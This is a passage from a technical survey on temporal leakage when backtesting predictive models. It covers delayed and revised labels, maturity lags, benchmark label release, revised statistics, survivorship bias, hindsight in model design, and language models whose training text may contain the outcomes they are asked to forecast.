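| PostgreSQL | 65.0% | 57.4% | 58.0% | 30.9% |
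| Xorg | 69.0% | 42.4% | 62.0% | 15.6% |
| Eclipse | 59.0% | 45.1% | 48.0% | 17.2% |
| Lucene | 58.0% | 46.2% | 46.0% | 21.7% |
| Jackrabbit | 72.0% | 59.9% | 72.0% | 41.7% |

Precision fell by an average of 18.4 percentage points, from 55.5–72.0% in cross-validation to 18.5–59.9% in time order. At Cisco, more than half of the warnings were right in cross-validation, but fewer than one in five were right in time order. Tan considered precision crucial because developers who see many false warnings are likely to ignore the tool.

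Leakage explains only part of the drop. On the six open-source projects, cross-validation also trained on roughly six to ten times as many changes as the time-ordered test, which used between about 1,100 and 1,800 on average. But the time-ordered test still slightly overstated performance. Tan tested changes in blocks and labelled the training changes using what was known at the end of each block, so a fix made during the block could still correct a training label. The blocks lasted from 8 days for Linux to a year for Cisco.

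Tan also left a gap between the training changes and the test block, which works like a maturity lag because it gives people time to find the faults. Without the gap, the newest training changes are mostly labelled clean, even when they are faulty. A gap of about ten weeks raised precision on Jackrabbit by 14.4 points on average, and a gap of a year raised it on PostgreSQL by 15.5 points. Waiting can therefore improve the model as well as the test. For a similar reason, Tan tested no changes from the last part of each record, leaving out between 1.5 and 6.2 years on the open-source projects.

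In *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*, Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015) separated the effect of late labels from the effect of case order. They used 1.1 million programs that people had submitted over two and a half years to VirusTotal, a website that runs dozens of antivirus products on each submission. They tested one detector in three ways, always scoring it against the best labels available at the end, and compared the share of malicious programs it caught when it wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless ones.

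| Test | Order of programs | Training labels | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation | Ignored | Final | about 92% |
| Date-ordered programs | Respected | Final | 91% |
| Date-ordered programs and labels | Respected | As known at the time | 72% |

Putting the programs in date order removed only about one point of the inflation, and using the labels available at the time removed the other 19. The early labels mostly erred by marking malware as benign, because antivirus products often miss new malware and catch it later. Among programs scanned more than once, 29.6% gained at least five detections between their first and last scans, and only 0.25% lost that many. Training on the final labels therefore gave the detector information from scans that had not yet happened.

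A further experiment shows that combining a fixed lag with labels from today's record can overstate detection. Miller and colleagues revealed each program's final label a set time after the program first appeared. At a 1% false-alarm rate, detection was 76% with the labels known at the time, 80% when the final labels arrived after four weeks, and 84% when they arrived after one week. They regard the higher figures as upper bounds, because malware can go undetected for much longer than these delays. An evaluator who sets a four-week lag and then uses the final labels assumes that every label was correct after four weeks.

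### Outcomes fed back too early in a benchmark

A shared test can contain the same mistake, which then affects everyone who uses it. In *Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026) audited four data sets in the Temporal Graph Benchmark, a public collection of tests for models of networks that change over time. In these networks, a *node* might be a music listener, and an *edge* is a recorded interaction, such as listening to a genre. The model has to predict how a node's later interactions will be divided, such as the share of a person's listening that will go to each genre. The benchmark calculates the true shares, which are the *label*, from the edges within a certain period, called the label's *window*.

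Wang and colleagues give every label two times. The *query time* is the prediction date, when the model has to predict the label. The *availability time* is when the label's window ends and all the interactions it summarizes have happened. Under the maturity rule, a label may serve as an input to a later prediction only if its availability time is no later than that prediction's query time. A separate condition limits the edges to those from before the query time.

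The benchmark broke the rule for labels on three of the data sets, which cover music genres, Reddit posts and cryptocurrency tokens. Its evaluation program gave each label to the model immediately after scoring the prediction, which Wang and colleagues call *early label release*. In the Reddit data, a label dated 1 June describes activity on 6 June, so nobody could calculate it before 7 June. The model already had this label on 2 June, when it had to predict activity on 7 June, so it was forecasting one day ahead instead of five.

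The documentation had hidden the size of the problem, because it described each label as a summary of the following week. To find the real window, Wang and colleagues built a probe that needs only the labels and the edges:

1. Take 20 label dates from each data set, and up to 300 nodes for each date.
2. For every day from eight days before the label date to eight days after it, add up each node's interactions.
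3. Measure how closely the shares on that day resemble the label.
4. Measure *coverage*, the fraction of the labelled nodes that had any interaction on that day. A node has a label only if it was active during the window, so the true window must have full coverage.

On the Reddit and token data, the resemblance peaked sharply five days after the label date, and coverage reached 100% on that day and stayed below 75% on every other. A label for a whole week would resemble all seven days about equally, so this pattern pointed to a single day, and the program that generates the labels confirmed it. On the genre data, the window overlapped two calendar days, so the researchers used the end of the later one. In the fourth data set, on trade between countries, the labels arrived on time and the leak came through the edges instead.

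The fix holds each label in a queue for six or seven days and leaves the targets, dates and scoring unchanged. Wang and colleagues applied it in training as well as testing, since a model trained with early labels would learn to depend on them. They rejected the simpler fix of changing each label's date to when it became available, because the model could then calculate the answer from edges it had already seen, much as the company could calculate a project's duration on the day it finished.

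The benchmark scores each ranking of candidates by *NDCG@10* (normalized discounted cumulative gain over the top ten). Each of the model's top ten candidates contributes its true share divided by log₂(rank + 1), so a share counts for less the lower the model ranks it. The benchmark then divides the total by the total for the best possible ranking, so the score is at most 1. Suppose a listener's true shares are 0.6 rock, 0.3 jazz and 0.1 folk, and the model ranks jazz first, rock second and folk third. The total is 0.3 + 0.6/1.585 + 0.1/2 = 0.73, the best possible total is 0.84, and NDCG@10 is 0.87.

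After the repair, every method that used only past labels lost between 3% and 17% of its score, and a method that blended labels and edges lost between 2% and 12%. The table gives scores before and after the repair for four of the eight methods, including both versions of NAVIS, the leading learned method.

| Method | Genre | Reddit | Token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the latest label | 0.357 → 0.311 | 0.369 → 0.308 | 0.430 → 0.362 |
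| Long-run average of past labels | 0.530 → 0.511 | 0.572 → 0.555 | 0.486 → 0.440 |
| NAVIS with past labels | 0.527 → 0.501 | 0.569 → 0.549 | 0.513 → 0.439 |
| NAVIS with edges only | 0.520 → 0.520 | 0.552 → 0.552 | 0.444 → 0.444 |

Repeating the latest label lost the most performance, because that label had been closest to the target day. Most of the loss came from withholding labels from the last few days. On the Reddit data, a delay of only three days caused 70–90% of the full loss.

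The rankings changed too. NAVIS with past labels fell from joint first to seventh on token and from fourth to sixth on genre and Reddit. Before the repair, NAVIS did better with past labels than with edges on all three datasets. Afterwards it did better with edges, though by only 0.003 on Reddit and 0.005 on token, so anyone choosing between the two versions from the original scores would have picked the worse one. *Kendall's τ*, which is 1 when two rankings are the same and about 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.59 for genre, 0.69 for Reddit and 0.46 for token between the rankings before and after the repair.

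This comparison isolates the effect of outcome timing better than Tan's does, because the predictions, their dates and their targets stayed the same. But it covers only one learned method, which Wang and colleagues did not retune after the repair. They also released each label as soon as anyone could have calculated it. Real systems usually get labels later, so methods that rely on past labels would probably do even worse in practice.

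### Predicting a case again while its outcome is pending

The company could also update its prediction while a project is still running. In *Performance measures for evolving predictions under delayed labelling classification*, Grzenda, Gomes and Bifet show how to evaluate such updates. For each case, they divide the time between the first prediction and the outcome into 100 equal parts. They then calculate the model's accuracy in each part over all cases, along with the accuracy of the first and final predictions.

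They use a weighted average to summarize everything except the final prediction. The parts of the wait are numbered from *b* = 0 (the first prediction) to 100, and part *b* has weight (1/α)^(b/100). If α = 2, the first prediction counts twice as much as the last part. If α = 1, all parts count equally, which suits a display of expected arrival times. A larger α suits bankruptcy predictions, where an early warning is worth much more than a late one.

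Scoring the final predictions instead of the first can reverse the ranking of two methods. In one test, models had to predict at least 24 hours ahead whether the electricity price would rise or fall. A method that repeated the last known outcome was right 49.8% of the time at first. Just before the outcome arrived, it was right 85.4% of the time and was the best of seven methods. A nearest-neighbour method, which looks for similar recent cases, was the best at first with 64.4% but reached only 71.6% at the end. A replay that scored the final predictions would choose the method that was right only about half the time when the forecast was needed.

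Predicting each case repeatedly also offers a partial test of learning, because the first and final accuracy are measured on the same cases and a difference can't come from easier cases. In data on flights to Atlanta, the nearest-neighbour method's accuracy rose from 44.7% at planned departure to 50.3% at planned arrival, while the accuracy of always predicting the most common outcome stayed at about 48.5%. But this method keeps only a limited number of recent cases. It improved without needing a larger record, because its cases were newer and reflected, for example, delays at the airport that day.

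## How long to wait before treating an outcome as known

A short maturity lag lets wrong outcomes (*label noise*) into the training set, while a long one leaves the model with fewer and older cases. Older cases do harm when there is drift, because they reflect conditions that no longer hold. The best lag therefore depends on how fast outcomes settle and how fast conditions change.

### A worked example

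Suppose the company also wants to predict whether each change to its programs contains a fault. It has kept records for 24 months and makes 100 changes a month, 20 of them faulty. A change counts as clean until somebody finds a fault in it. People find 30% of the faults within one month of the change, 50% within three months, 70% within six, 90% within twelve and all within 24, at a steady rate between those points. Eight months ago, the company adopted a new way of testing its programs.

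The model trains on every change at least as old as the lag, using today's labels.

| Lag | Training changes | Faulty changes among them | Faulty but labelled clean | Changes made since the new testing began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2,300 | 460 | 84 (18%) | 700 |
| 3 months | 2,100 | 420 | 60 (14%) | 500 |
| 6 months | 1,800 | 360 | 36 (10%) | 200 |
| 12 months | 1,200 | 240 | 12 (5%) | 0 |

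Lengthening the lag from one month to twelve removes 72 wrong labels, but it also removes almost half of the training set, including every change made since the new testing began. The longer lag may be worthwhile if the new testing made little difference to which changes are faulty. If it made a large difference, the model should be trained on some of the recent changes, even if some of their labels are wrong.

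The lag also affects a test for improvement, because the training labels become more accurate as the record grows. With a lag of three months, 27% of the faulty training changes have the wrong label after one year of records, 14% after two years and 5% after five. The model may improve partly because people have had longer to find the old faults. With a lag of twelve months, the share falls only from 5% after two years to about 1% after five. If the model's error falls clearly with the short lag but hardly at all with the long one, more accurate labels are a likely reason for the improvement.

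### Choosing a lag

The evaluator can choose a lag in four steps:

1. Select cases that are old enough for nearly all their outcomes to have settled.
2. Plot the share of those outcomes that had settled against the time since prediction.
3. Choose a share, such as 90%, and read off the lag at which the curve reaches it. In the example, this is 12 months.
4. Repeat the replay with shorter and longer lags, and score the same cases each time against the latest labels.

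Recent cases would distort the curve because only the faults that are quickest to find have been discovered in them so far. The curve should also cover only changes that turned out to be faulty. In the example, 86% of all labels are right after one month, but only because most changes are clean.

A curve drawn from the whole record uses information from after the early prediction dates. To avoid this, the evaluator can draw the curve from an early period and fix the main lag before looking at the results. Choosing the lag with the lowest error in the final replay would introduce selection bias, as reporting only the best of several models would.

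With a long lag, the replay starts later, so the comparison in step 4 should include only cases that have a prediction at every lag. If the error falls as the lag grows, wrong labels are probably the larger problem. Tan's gains in precision from leaving a gap before the test block fit this pattern. If the error rises, the cause is fewer or older training cases. To separate these causes, the evaluator can rerun the short lag after randomly removing training cases until its training set is the same size as the long lag's. Any remaining advantage for the short lag then comes from newer cases.

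### How long software faults stay hidden

In the ten projects that Cabral and colleagues studied, the median time to find a fault ranged from 15 to 416.5 days, though some faults took only one day to find. The table shows the times in days for five of the projects.

| Project | A quarter of faults found | Half found | Three quarters found | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | 2 | 15 | 140 | 2,078 |
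| Camel | 2 | 29 | 266 | 3,346 |
| Nova | 20 | 97 | 268 | 2,355 |
| Tomcat | 11 | 201 | 871 | 4,210 |
| Spring Integration | 75 | 417 | 1,030 | 3,542 |

Cabral and colleagues chose a waiting time of 90 days. In eight of the ten projects, the median time to find a fault was below or fairly close to 90 days, so about half or more of the faults would have been found by then. They decided against a longer wait because McIntosh and Kamei had recommended training only on changes from the past 90 days, since older changes could mislead the model.

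This compromise produces a lot of label noise. The median delay was above 90 days in six of the ten projects, so more than half of their faulty changes would first enter the training set as clean. Waiting until three quarters of the faults were known would take 140 days for Brackets and almost three years for Spring Integration. The true delays are probably longer, because the data exclude faults that nobody had found by the end of the record. The two 90-day rules also conflict, because a model that labels a change clean only after 90 days and discards everything older than 90 days has no clean changes to learn from.

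### Scoring a model while it is in use

A company that monitors a model in use has to score it on labels that arrive late and may be wrong. Song and Minku, in *A Procedure to Continuously Evaluate Predictive Performance of Just-In-Time Software Defect Prediction*, measured how far this makes the estimated score differ from the true one. They used the first 5,000 changes from each of 13 GitHub projects. To get labels they could treat as true, they found the delay within which 99% of a project's known faults had been found, and left out all changes more recent than that.

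Their score was the *G-mean*, the square root of the share of faulty changes the model catches times the share of clean changes it correctly passes. A model that catches 80% of the faulty changes and passes 45% of the clean ones scores √(0.80 × 0.45) = 0.60. They defined the validity of an estimate as

1 − |true score − estimated score|.

The true score at any moment covers all changes up to then, with their true labels. The estimated score relies mainly on changes at least as old as the waiting time, with the labels known by then.

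With a 15-day wait, about half of the faulty changes were mislabeled "clean". A 90-day wait lowered this share by a median of 26 percentage points across the projects. But the longer wait usually made the estimate less valid, by a median of 3.7 points (p = 0.005 for the overall effect of waiting time). The choice of wait changed validity by less than one point in some projects and by about 25 points in VS Code.

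Drift appears to be the explanation. Label noise alone lowered validity by a median of only 0.4 points, and by about 3 at most. But a score with a 90-day wait mostly reflects performance three months earlier, and the model's accuracy may have changed since. Song and Minku therefore recommend a 15-day wait for monitoring when drift is likely or nothing is known about it, and a longer wait when drift is rare.

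Across all 13 projects, Song and Minku found no strong correlation between the time taken to find faults and the best wait. The two seemed related in some projects. Nova's median delay was 97 days and its best wait was 90 days, while Broadleaf's were 43 and 15. The lack of a strong overall correlation is a good reason to compare several lags instead of relying on the settlement curve alone, although these results concern scoring a model rather than training it.

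They also found that faults took longer to discover as projects matured. The median share of faulty changes labelled clean was 13 points higher over the first 5,000 changes than over the first 1,000. In a replay with a fixed lag, the newest training labels may therefore become less accurate over time, which could hide an improvement in the model. A settlement curve drawn from early cases would miss this, so the evaluator should recheck the curve on later cases.

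### Whether the lag changes which model looks best

Song and Minku also compared versions of one method that differed only in the waiting time used for training. They ranked the versions by true score and by estimated score, and measured the agreement with Kendall's τ. With a 15-day wait for scoring, the two rankings matched in seven of the 13 projects, and τ was 0.67 in the other six. With a 30-day wait, they matched in eight projects, but τ was −0.33 in Django. With a 60-day wait, they matched in all 13.

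The perfect agreement at 60 days is weaker evidence than it looks because there were only two versions to rank, compared with three at 30 days and four at 15. The number fell because the scoring wait could not exceed the training wait. The values of τ imply that 12 of the 130 pairwise comparisons put the two versions in the wrong order, all of them at 15 or 30 days. The lag therefore seldom changed which version looked better, but the study did not compare different kinds of model, and wrong labels may affect some methods much more than others.

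### Scoring a model after the fact

The waiting time mattered much less when the same research group scored models at the end of the record, as a replay does. Song, Minku and Yao (2023), in *On the Validity of Retrospective Predictive Performance Evaluation Procedures*, used the same 13 projects and waiting times, but took all the labels for scoring at once, when they collected the data. In this design, the waiting time sets only how old a change must be to count as clean.

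| Result | Scoring during use | Scoring at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes labelled clean, 15-day wait | about 50% | about 30% |
| Median drop in that share with a 90-day wait | 26 points | 15 points |
| Largest effect of label noise on validity | about 3 points | about 2 points |
| Effect of the scoring wait on validity | significant (p = 0.005) | not significant (p = 0.564) |

Song and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. When scoring happens at the end, most changes are far older than the minimum, so people have had more time to find faults in them. The scores are also less out of date, because during use every estimate lags behind the model's current accuracy by the waiting time. At the end, a longer wait only removes a few more of the newest changes from a long record, so the small gain from cleaner labels and the small loss from having fewer changes roughly cancel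 out.

The wait before scoring therefore matters little for an average score over a replay, at least within the range of 15 to 90 days that Song and colleagues tested. A test for improvement needs more care because the wrong labels are concentrated among the newest cases, and an average over thousands of changes can hide errors at the end of the series. The result also doesn't justify a short lag for training, because they studied how well the procedure measured accuracy, not how accurate the models were.

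### What late labels cost in accuracy

Delayed labels can make a model less accurate even if every label is correct when it arrives. Csaba, Zhang and colleagues measured this effect in *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*, using image classifiers that learned from a continuous stream. At each step, the model classified a new batch of images and then trained on the labels for images from a fixed number of steps earlier.

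On a task of identifying where photos were taken, accuracy was 20.2% when labels arrived without delay, 15.8% with a delay of 10 steps, 12.8% with 50 and 11.7% with 100. The first 10 steps of delay caused more than half of the drop in accuracy. The stream had roughly 300,000 steps, so even the longest delay withheld well under 1% of the labels. The drop must therefore come almost entirely from missing the newest labels. Part of it may occur because consecutive photos are alike, which helps a model that can learn from the previous photo immediately.

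The effect of delay varied with the data. On landmark photos, the first 10 steps of delay lowered performance by 7.9 points, and the next 90 reduced it by only 1.5 more. On satellite images, which changed less over time, each increase in the delay lowered performance by roughly two to three points. On yearbook portraits, performance without delay dipped slightly when men's appearance changed in the 1970s and soon recovered. With delays of 10 and 50 steps, it fell further and took longer to recover.

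Training more on the delayed labels did not make up for the delay. Csaba and colleagues also tried 12 methods that used the newest images without their labels, but none beat waiting for the labels when all had the same computing budget. Their own method did better by retraining on older labelled images that resembled the newest ones, and in some settings it recovered all the accuracy lost to the delay.

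Newer results on tabular data also show large losses in accuracy. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Region Enhanced Online Learning Method for Intermediate Verification Latency*, used 22 artificial data sets and 11 real ones. With a delay of 1,000 cases, a model that waited for its labels averaged 83.5% accuracy on the artificial data, against 86.9% with no delay. On the real data, it averaged 62.0% against 78.9%. Accuracy generally fell as the delay grew from 50 to 2,000 cases, and several methods lost nearly 20 percentage points on two of the real data sets.

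Zhong and colleagues tried to recover some of the lost accuracy by looking for regions of the input data that had not shifted. In those regions, their method trained on guessed labels straight away and gave the true labels extra weight when they arrived. This raised accuracy on the real data by 1.2 points, about 7% of what had been lost. An evaluator who ignores the delay would therefore credit the model with accuracy that even a specialised method mostly failed to recover.

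Delay hurts performance much less when drift is mild. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* tested artificial data with average delays of up to 70,000 cases. Performance fell very little when the rule linking inputs to outcomes changed only slightly, and some models improved.

In the same study's fraud example, the number of cases mattered more than their age. A bank had to predict whether a newly added account number would be used for fraud within 30 days. It learned of most frauds within a few days and labelled accounts with no known fraud genuine after 30 days, so the lag matched the prediction period. The study scored models by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. Fewer than one account in a thousand was fraudulent, so random guessing would score about 0.1%.

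| Training data for the same method | Average score, January–August 2022 |
|---|---|
| Latest labelled month, refitted monthly | 19.2% |
| First three months, never refitted | 19.9% |
| Latest three labelled months, refitted monthly | 23.4% |

Refitting on one recent month did slightly worse than keeping an old model trained on three months, because one month held too few frauds to learn from. Refitting on three recent months did best. When the outcome is this rare, a longer lag may do little harm if the model can still train on several months of older cases, but it can hurt a model that trains only on a short window.

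### Reporting the lag

A reader can't check a lag from its length alone. "A lag of 180 days" could mean that every outcome waited 180 days, or that only clean changes did. It could also mean that the evaluator waited 180 days and then used labels from today's record, which may include corrections made years later. A report should give the following details:

- the length of the lag, the date it starts from, and whether outcomes that arrive early wait too;
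- the share of outcomes that had settled by the end of the lag, and the cases used to calculate it;
- the date of the labels used for training and the date of those used for scoring;
- how the evaluator chose the lag, and whether this was before seeing the results;
- the error at several lags on the same test cases, with the size and typical age of the training set at each lag.

Once the invented company has three years of records, its description might read: "Each change enters training 180 days after submission, with its label as known on the prediction date. People had found 70% of the faults in first-year changes within 180 days of submission. The company followed each of those faulty changes for at least two years. It chose the 180-day lag before running the replay, then repeated the replay with lags of 30, 90 and 365 days. Scoring uses the labels known on the last day of the record."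 With the dated labels, a reader could recalculate the 70%, rebuild the training set for any prediction date and check whether the result depends on the lag.

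## Leaks that the maturity rule does not stop

The maturity rule controls when outcomes enter the training set, so it stops only leaks through those outcomes. Later information can also reach the model through its inputs, the selection of cases in the record, and the person who designs the method. A language model's pretraining data may also describe the outcomes.

### Inputs edited after the prediction date

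Suppose the company started project B in March 2021 with a team of four. The project ran late, so in November the manager added three people and changed the team size in the record to seven. If the replay uses the updated figure to predict B's duration as of its start date, it gives the model a sign that the project later ran into trouble.

Software teams often edit such fields. *Story points changes in agile iterative development* (Pasuksmit, Thongtanunam and Karunasekera, 2022) examined 19,349 work items from seven open-source projects. The teams estimated each item's effort in story points, a relative unit. On average, they changed the estimate for about 10% of items after assigning them to a short planning period. More than half of these changes were increases, typically of 58–100%. The changed estimates tended to match development time better than the originals, so an evaluator who used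 the final figures would give the model a better estimate than the team had when it planned the work.

The evaluator can check for this leak by rebuilding each input from its edit history. Jira, a widely used program for tracking work, can store the old value, new value, editor and time of every change to a field, as *Mining Issue Trackers* (2024) describes. For a prediction on 1 September, the evaluator takes the last value entered by that date. Later edits can affect a lot of data. *Issue Tracking Ecosystems* (2025) found 13 million field changes that people made after creating the item, 44% of all the changes in its data. If an input has no edit history, the evaluator should leave it out unless nobody could have changed it.

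An input that is completed late can reveal the outcome a model is meant to predict. Hospitals record diagnoses as standard billing codes, which staff finalise only after the patient has left. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used only these codes to predict whether patients would die in hospital. Its three models reached an AUC of 0.971 to 0.976, and some of the strongest predictors were codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. Splitting the admissions by date did not stop the leak, because the test cases' own inputs contained information from after the time of prediction.

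Ramadan and colleagues also reviewed 92 published studies that predicted an event during a hospital stay, and 37 of them used codes from the same stay. The experiment had no clean version for comparison, so it doesn't measure how much the codes inflated any of those results. The researchers recommend relying on the time the record system stored each value, because other dates can mislead. For example, staff assign the "present on admission" flag after they have coded the diagnosis, even though the flag looks safe to use.

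### Statistics revised after first publication

Some inputs come from public statistics, such as unemployment or hospital admissions, which agencies revise as more reports arrive. The data set as it stood on a particular date is called a *vintage*. If the evaluator downloads today's figures and cuts them off at the prediction date, the model gets revised figures instead of the vintage available on that date. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, warns that this may exaggerate a model's performance.

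*Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (Bracher and Funk, 2026) measured this effect in a result published in *Nature*. Aygün and colleagues had reported that software written by their AI system forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions 11% better than the combined forecast of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC's forecasts used the figures available each week, but the new forecasts were made afterwards using the final figures. Bracher and Funk grouped the forecasts by how much the latest figure available at the time was later revised. For each group, they divided the new method's weighted interval score, which measures the error of forecasts given as ranges, by the CDC's. A ratio below 1 means that the new method did better.

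| Later revision of the latest figure | Share of forecasts | Error compared with the CDC's |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

The new method's advantage was largest where the figures had changed most, and it had no advantage where they had barely changed. Nine of the 1,430 combinations of state and week accounted for 20% of the reported difference. The leak did not mean that the method was poor, since a revised version later made its forecasts in real time and came first for all three diseases it covered.

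The remedy is archived vintages. *Predictive Uncertainty with Revised Economic Data* (2026) uses them for two US price indexes, relying on official release dates and giving each forecast a single vintage published on or before its forecast date. The evaluator also has to decide which release counts as the outcome, since the first figure can differ from the one a year later.

Even a correct vintage mixes old, settled figures with new ones that may still be revised. A model trained on settled figures may give too much weight to the newest ones. Training on the first release of every figure avoids this, because the training inputs are then as provisional as the newest inputs on the prediction date.

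### Records that keep only survivors

Suppose the company deletes a project from its record when the client cancels it. The company started 50 projects in 2019, and clients later cancelled 10 of them, mostly ones that had dragged on, so today's record contains 40. Each of the 40 can satisfy the maturity rule, but the model never learns from the other 10, and the replay never tests it on them. The censored projects discussed earlier stay in the record until they finish, whereas these deleted projects leave no sign that they are missing.

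*Survivorship bias* is best known from finance. A common cause is testing a strategy on past years using today's members of the S&P 500, as *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025) explains. Ranse (2026), in *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices*, estimated the effect for an index of 250 smaller Indian companies between 2016 and 2025. An equal investment in each current member would have returned 26.17% a year, compared with 21.23% for all 1,437 companies that had ever belonged to the index. The Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return above a safe rate by its variability, was 1.160 for current members and 1.063 for the full group.

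These figures are approximate because Ranse had no historical membership lists and reconstructed them from each stock's price and trading volume. A portfolio of all past members also benefits from some hindsight unless it holds each company only while that company is in the index. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a smaller estimate of the bias for mutual funds, 0.9% a year.

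Survivorship bias can also affect test questions. Someone who writes questions about 2022 today will tend to ask about companies that still exist, a risk that *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) describes. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) found that only 48 of 80 studies of automated trading systems reported a control for survivorship bias.

To check for missing cases, the company can compare the number of projects in today's record with a count made at the time, such as the number of contracts signed each year. This check is especially important when testing for improvement, because older years have usually lost more cases. Projects from 2019 have had more time to be cancelled than last year's. If the cancelled projects were hard to predict, deleting them lowers the early errors more than the recent ones and can hide an improvement.

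### Methods designed with hindsight

An evaluator who has studied the whole record may let that knowledge influence the choice of inputs, even if no later data enters the model. Suppose the evaluator knows that the tool the company bought in December 2021 shortened its projects, and so includes "tools used" as an input from the start of the replay. Every value of that input has the correct date, but nobody designing the model in 2020 would have known that it would matter.

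The choice of test period can make a large difference to a backtest's result. *Toward Reliable Evaluation* describes a trading system whose reported return on Microsoft shares was 23.26%. Over a slightly different but equally reasonable period, and with trading costs included, the return was −22.04%. Because the period and the treatment of costs both changed, the comparison doesn't show how much of the reversal came from the dates.

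One safeguard is to record every design tried and set a higher standard for the best one. Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, did this for a system in which a language model searches for trading strategies. If *N* strategies have no skill, luck alone would give the best of them a Sharpe ratio of about

√V × [(1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N*e*))].

Here *V* is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the trials, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, *e* is about 2.718 and γ is about 0.577. The part in square brackets is about 1.6 for ten trials and 2.5 for a hundred. The company can apply the same reasoning to its errors. If luck makes the average errors of its designs vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 months, the best of ten designs will look about 0.3 months better than a typical one, and the best of a hundred about 0.5 months better.

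No strategy that the language model found passed Gencay's tests, in searches of up to 100 candidates. But correcting for the number of trials does not detect other leaks. Gencay planted a strategy that used future prices, and it passed every test for overfitting with a Sharpe ratio of 35. A log of trials also omits ideas that a designer rejected without testing because of what they remembered about the record. The only full protection against hindsight is to fix the design and then test it on cases that open afterwards.

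### Switching one convention at a time

An evaluator with limited time needs to know which of these mistakes inflate results the most. Comparing two separate backtests does not show this, because they usually differ in many ways. *When Alpha Disappears* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from one clean backtest and breaks one rule at a time.

They used daily prices for 439 large US companies and 186 large Chinese ones, with a separate test for each year from 2016 to 2024. In the clean version, the model ranks the companies after the market closes, using only information available by then. The backtest buys the top tenth at the next morning's opening price, and the model's target is the return over the following 5 or 20 days. Each leaky version changes one convention:

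- **Centred features:** averages and other rolling statistics include the next three days.
- **Same-day open:** the model sees the whole day's prices and trading volume, but the backtest buys at that morning's opening price.
- **Global normalisation:** the inputs are scaled with the mean and standard deviation of the whole record.
- **Two-sided graph:** the links between similar companies are based on returns from before and after the date.
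- **Same-day close:** the backtest buys at the same closing price that the model has just used.

Everything else stays fixed, so any difference from the clean result comes from the changed convention. The table shows the change in the Sharpe ratio after trading costs of 0.05%. The first two result columns cover ridge regression, a simple linear method, with a 5-day target. The last two are averages over four more complex models and both targets.

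| Change | Ridge, US | Ridge, China | Complex models, US | Complex models, China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred features | +19.43 | +21.70 | +12.10 | +15.68 |
| Same-day open | +21.65 | +26.16 | +12.04 | +15.94 |
| Global normalisation | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.09 | −0.01 |
| Two-sided graph | −0.05 | −0.05 | +0.10 | +0.11 |
| Same-day close | −0.03 | −0.16 | +0.07 | +0.06 |

Without leaks, ridge regression had Sharpe ratios of 0.68 in the US and 0.84 in China, so the first two mistakes turned modest results into impossibly high ones. Both gave the model part of the return it was supposed to predict, while the other three gave it little or no useful information. The result for global normalisation agrees with Roth and Sharma, who found that scaling had small effects with shuffled splits, and extends their finding to tests in date order.

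The average changes are small, but some individual changes were larger. For one model on US data with a 5-day target, global normalisation raised the Sharpe ratio by 0.38, from a clean value of −0.20. Some other changes were negative, so part of this increase may be noise. The study tested each mistake alone, so it does not show what several small leaks would do together.

A sixth method helped to separate the two large leaks. It ranked companies by their return over the previous 20 days, without any training. Centred features had no effect on it because it did not use them, but buying at the same-day open raised its Sharpe ratio by 5.4 in the US and 6.3 in China. The ranking included that day's price change, and the backtest bought before the change happened.

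Zhang and colleagues also altered the future data and checked whether earlier rankings moved. The clean version's scores stayed the same, while those with centred features changed. The company can use this as a general check by replacing every value dated after 1 September 2021 with random numbers and repeating the prediction for project D, which should not change. The check will miss a later value that has overwritten an earlier one but kept the earlier date.

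### Language models that may have read the outcome

The company could also give a language model a description of a new project and a list of finished ones, and ask how long the new one will take. The model has learned from text written up to its training cutoff. If the replay asks it about 2021 and its cutoff is in 2025, that text may describe the outcomes it is supposed to predict. Even a clean record does not prevent this leak, because it is inside the model. A company's private projects may never appear in the training text, but news about elections, share prices and open-source software does.

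FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs*, an article by a forecasting company, compares a model trained on later data to a human trader, who can't be tested on 2016 because they can't forget what happened afterward. The simplest solution is to test the model only on events after its training cutoff. This usually leaves only months of events to test on, because going further back would require an older, weaker model.

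### Why before-and-after scores are not enough

Evaluators commonly look for this leak by comparing a model's scores before and after its training cutoff, and they take a better score before the cutoff as a sign that the model memorised outcomes. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this comparison can't distinguish memorised outcomes from legitimate recent knowledge.

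Researchers tested five leading models on yes-or-no forecasting questions. For each model, they used only questions that resolved at least 30 days after its cutoff, so none of the outcomes could have been in its training text. They split the questions into an earlier and a later half and measured how much the model's Brier score improved on the crowd's. Four of the five models did better on the earlier half, by up to 0.061, so they failed the usual check for memorisation even though they could not have memorised the outcomes. A model knows more about events soon after its cutoff because it has read about the situation just before them, and that knowledge becomes less useful as time passes.

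The problem can't be solved with more questions. Let *g* be the time from the cutoff to the date when a question resolves, which is negative for questions that resolve before the cutoff. The model's measured error is

m(g) = m₀(g) − L(g),

where *m₀* is the error it would make using only legitimate knowledge and *L* is the reduction due to leakage. After the cutoff *L* is zero, so the measured error is the honest one. Before the cutoff, the evaluator sees only the difference between two unknown quantities.

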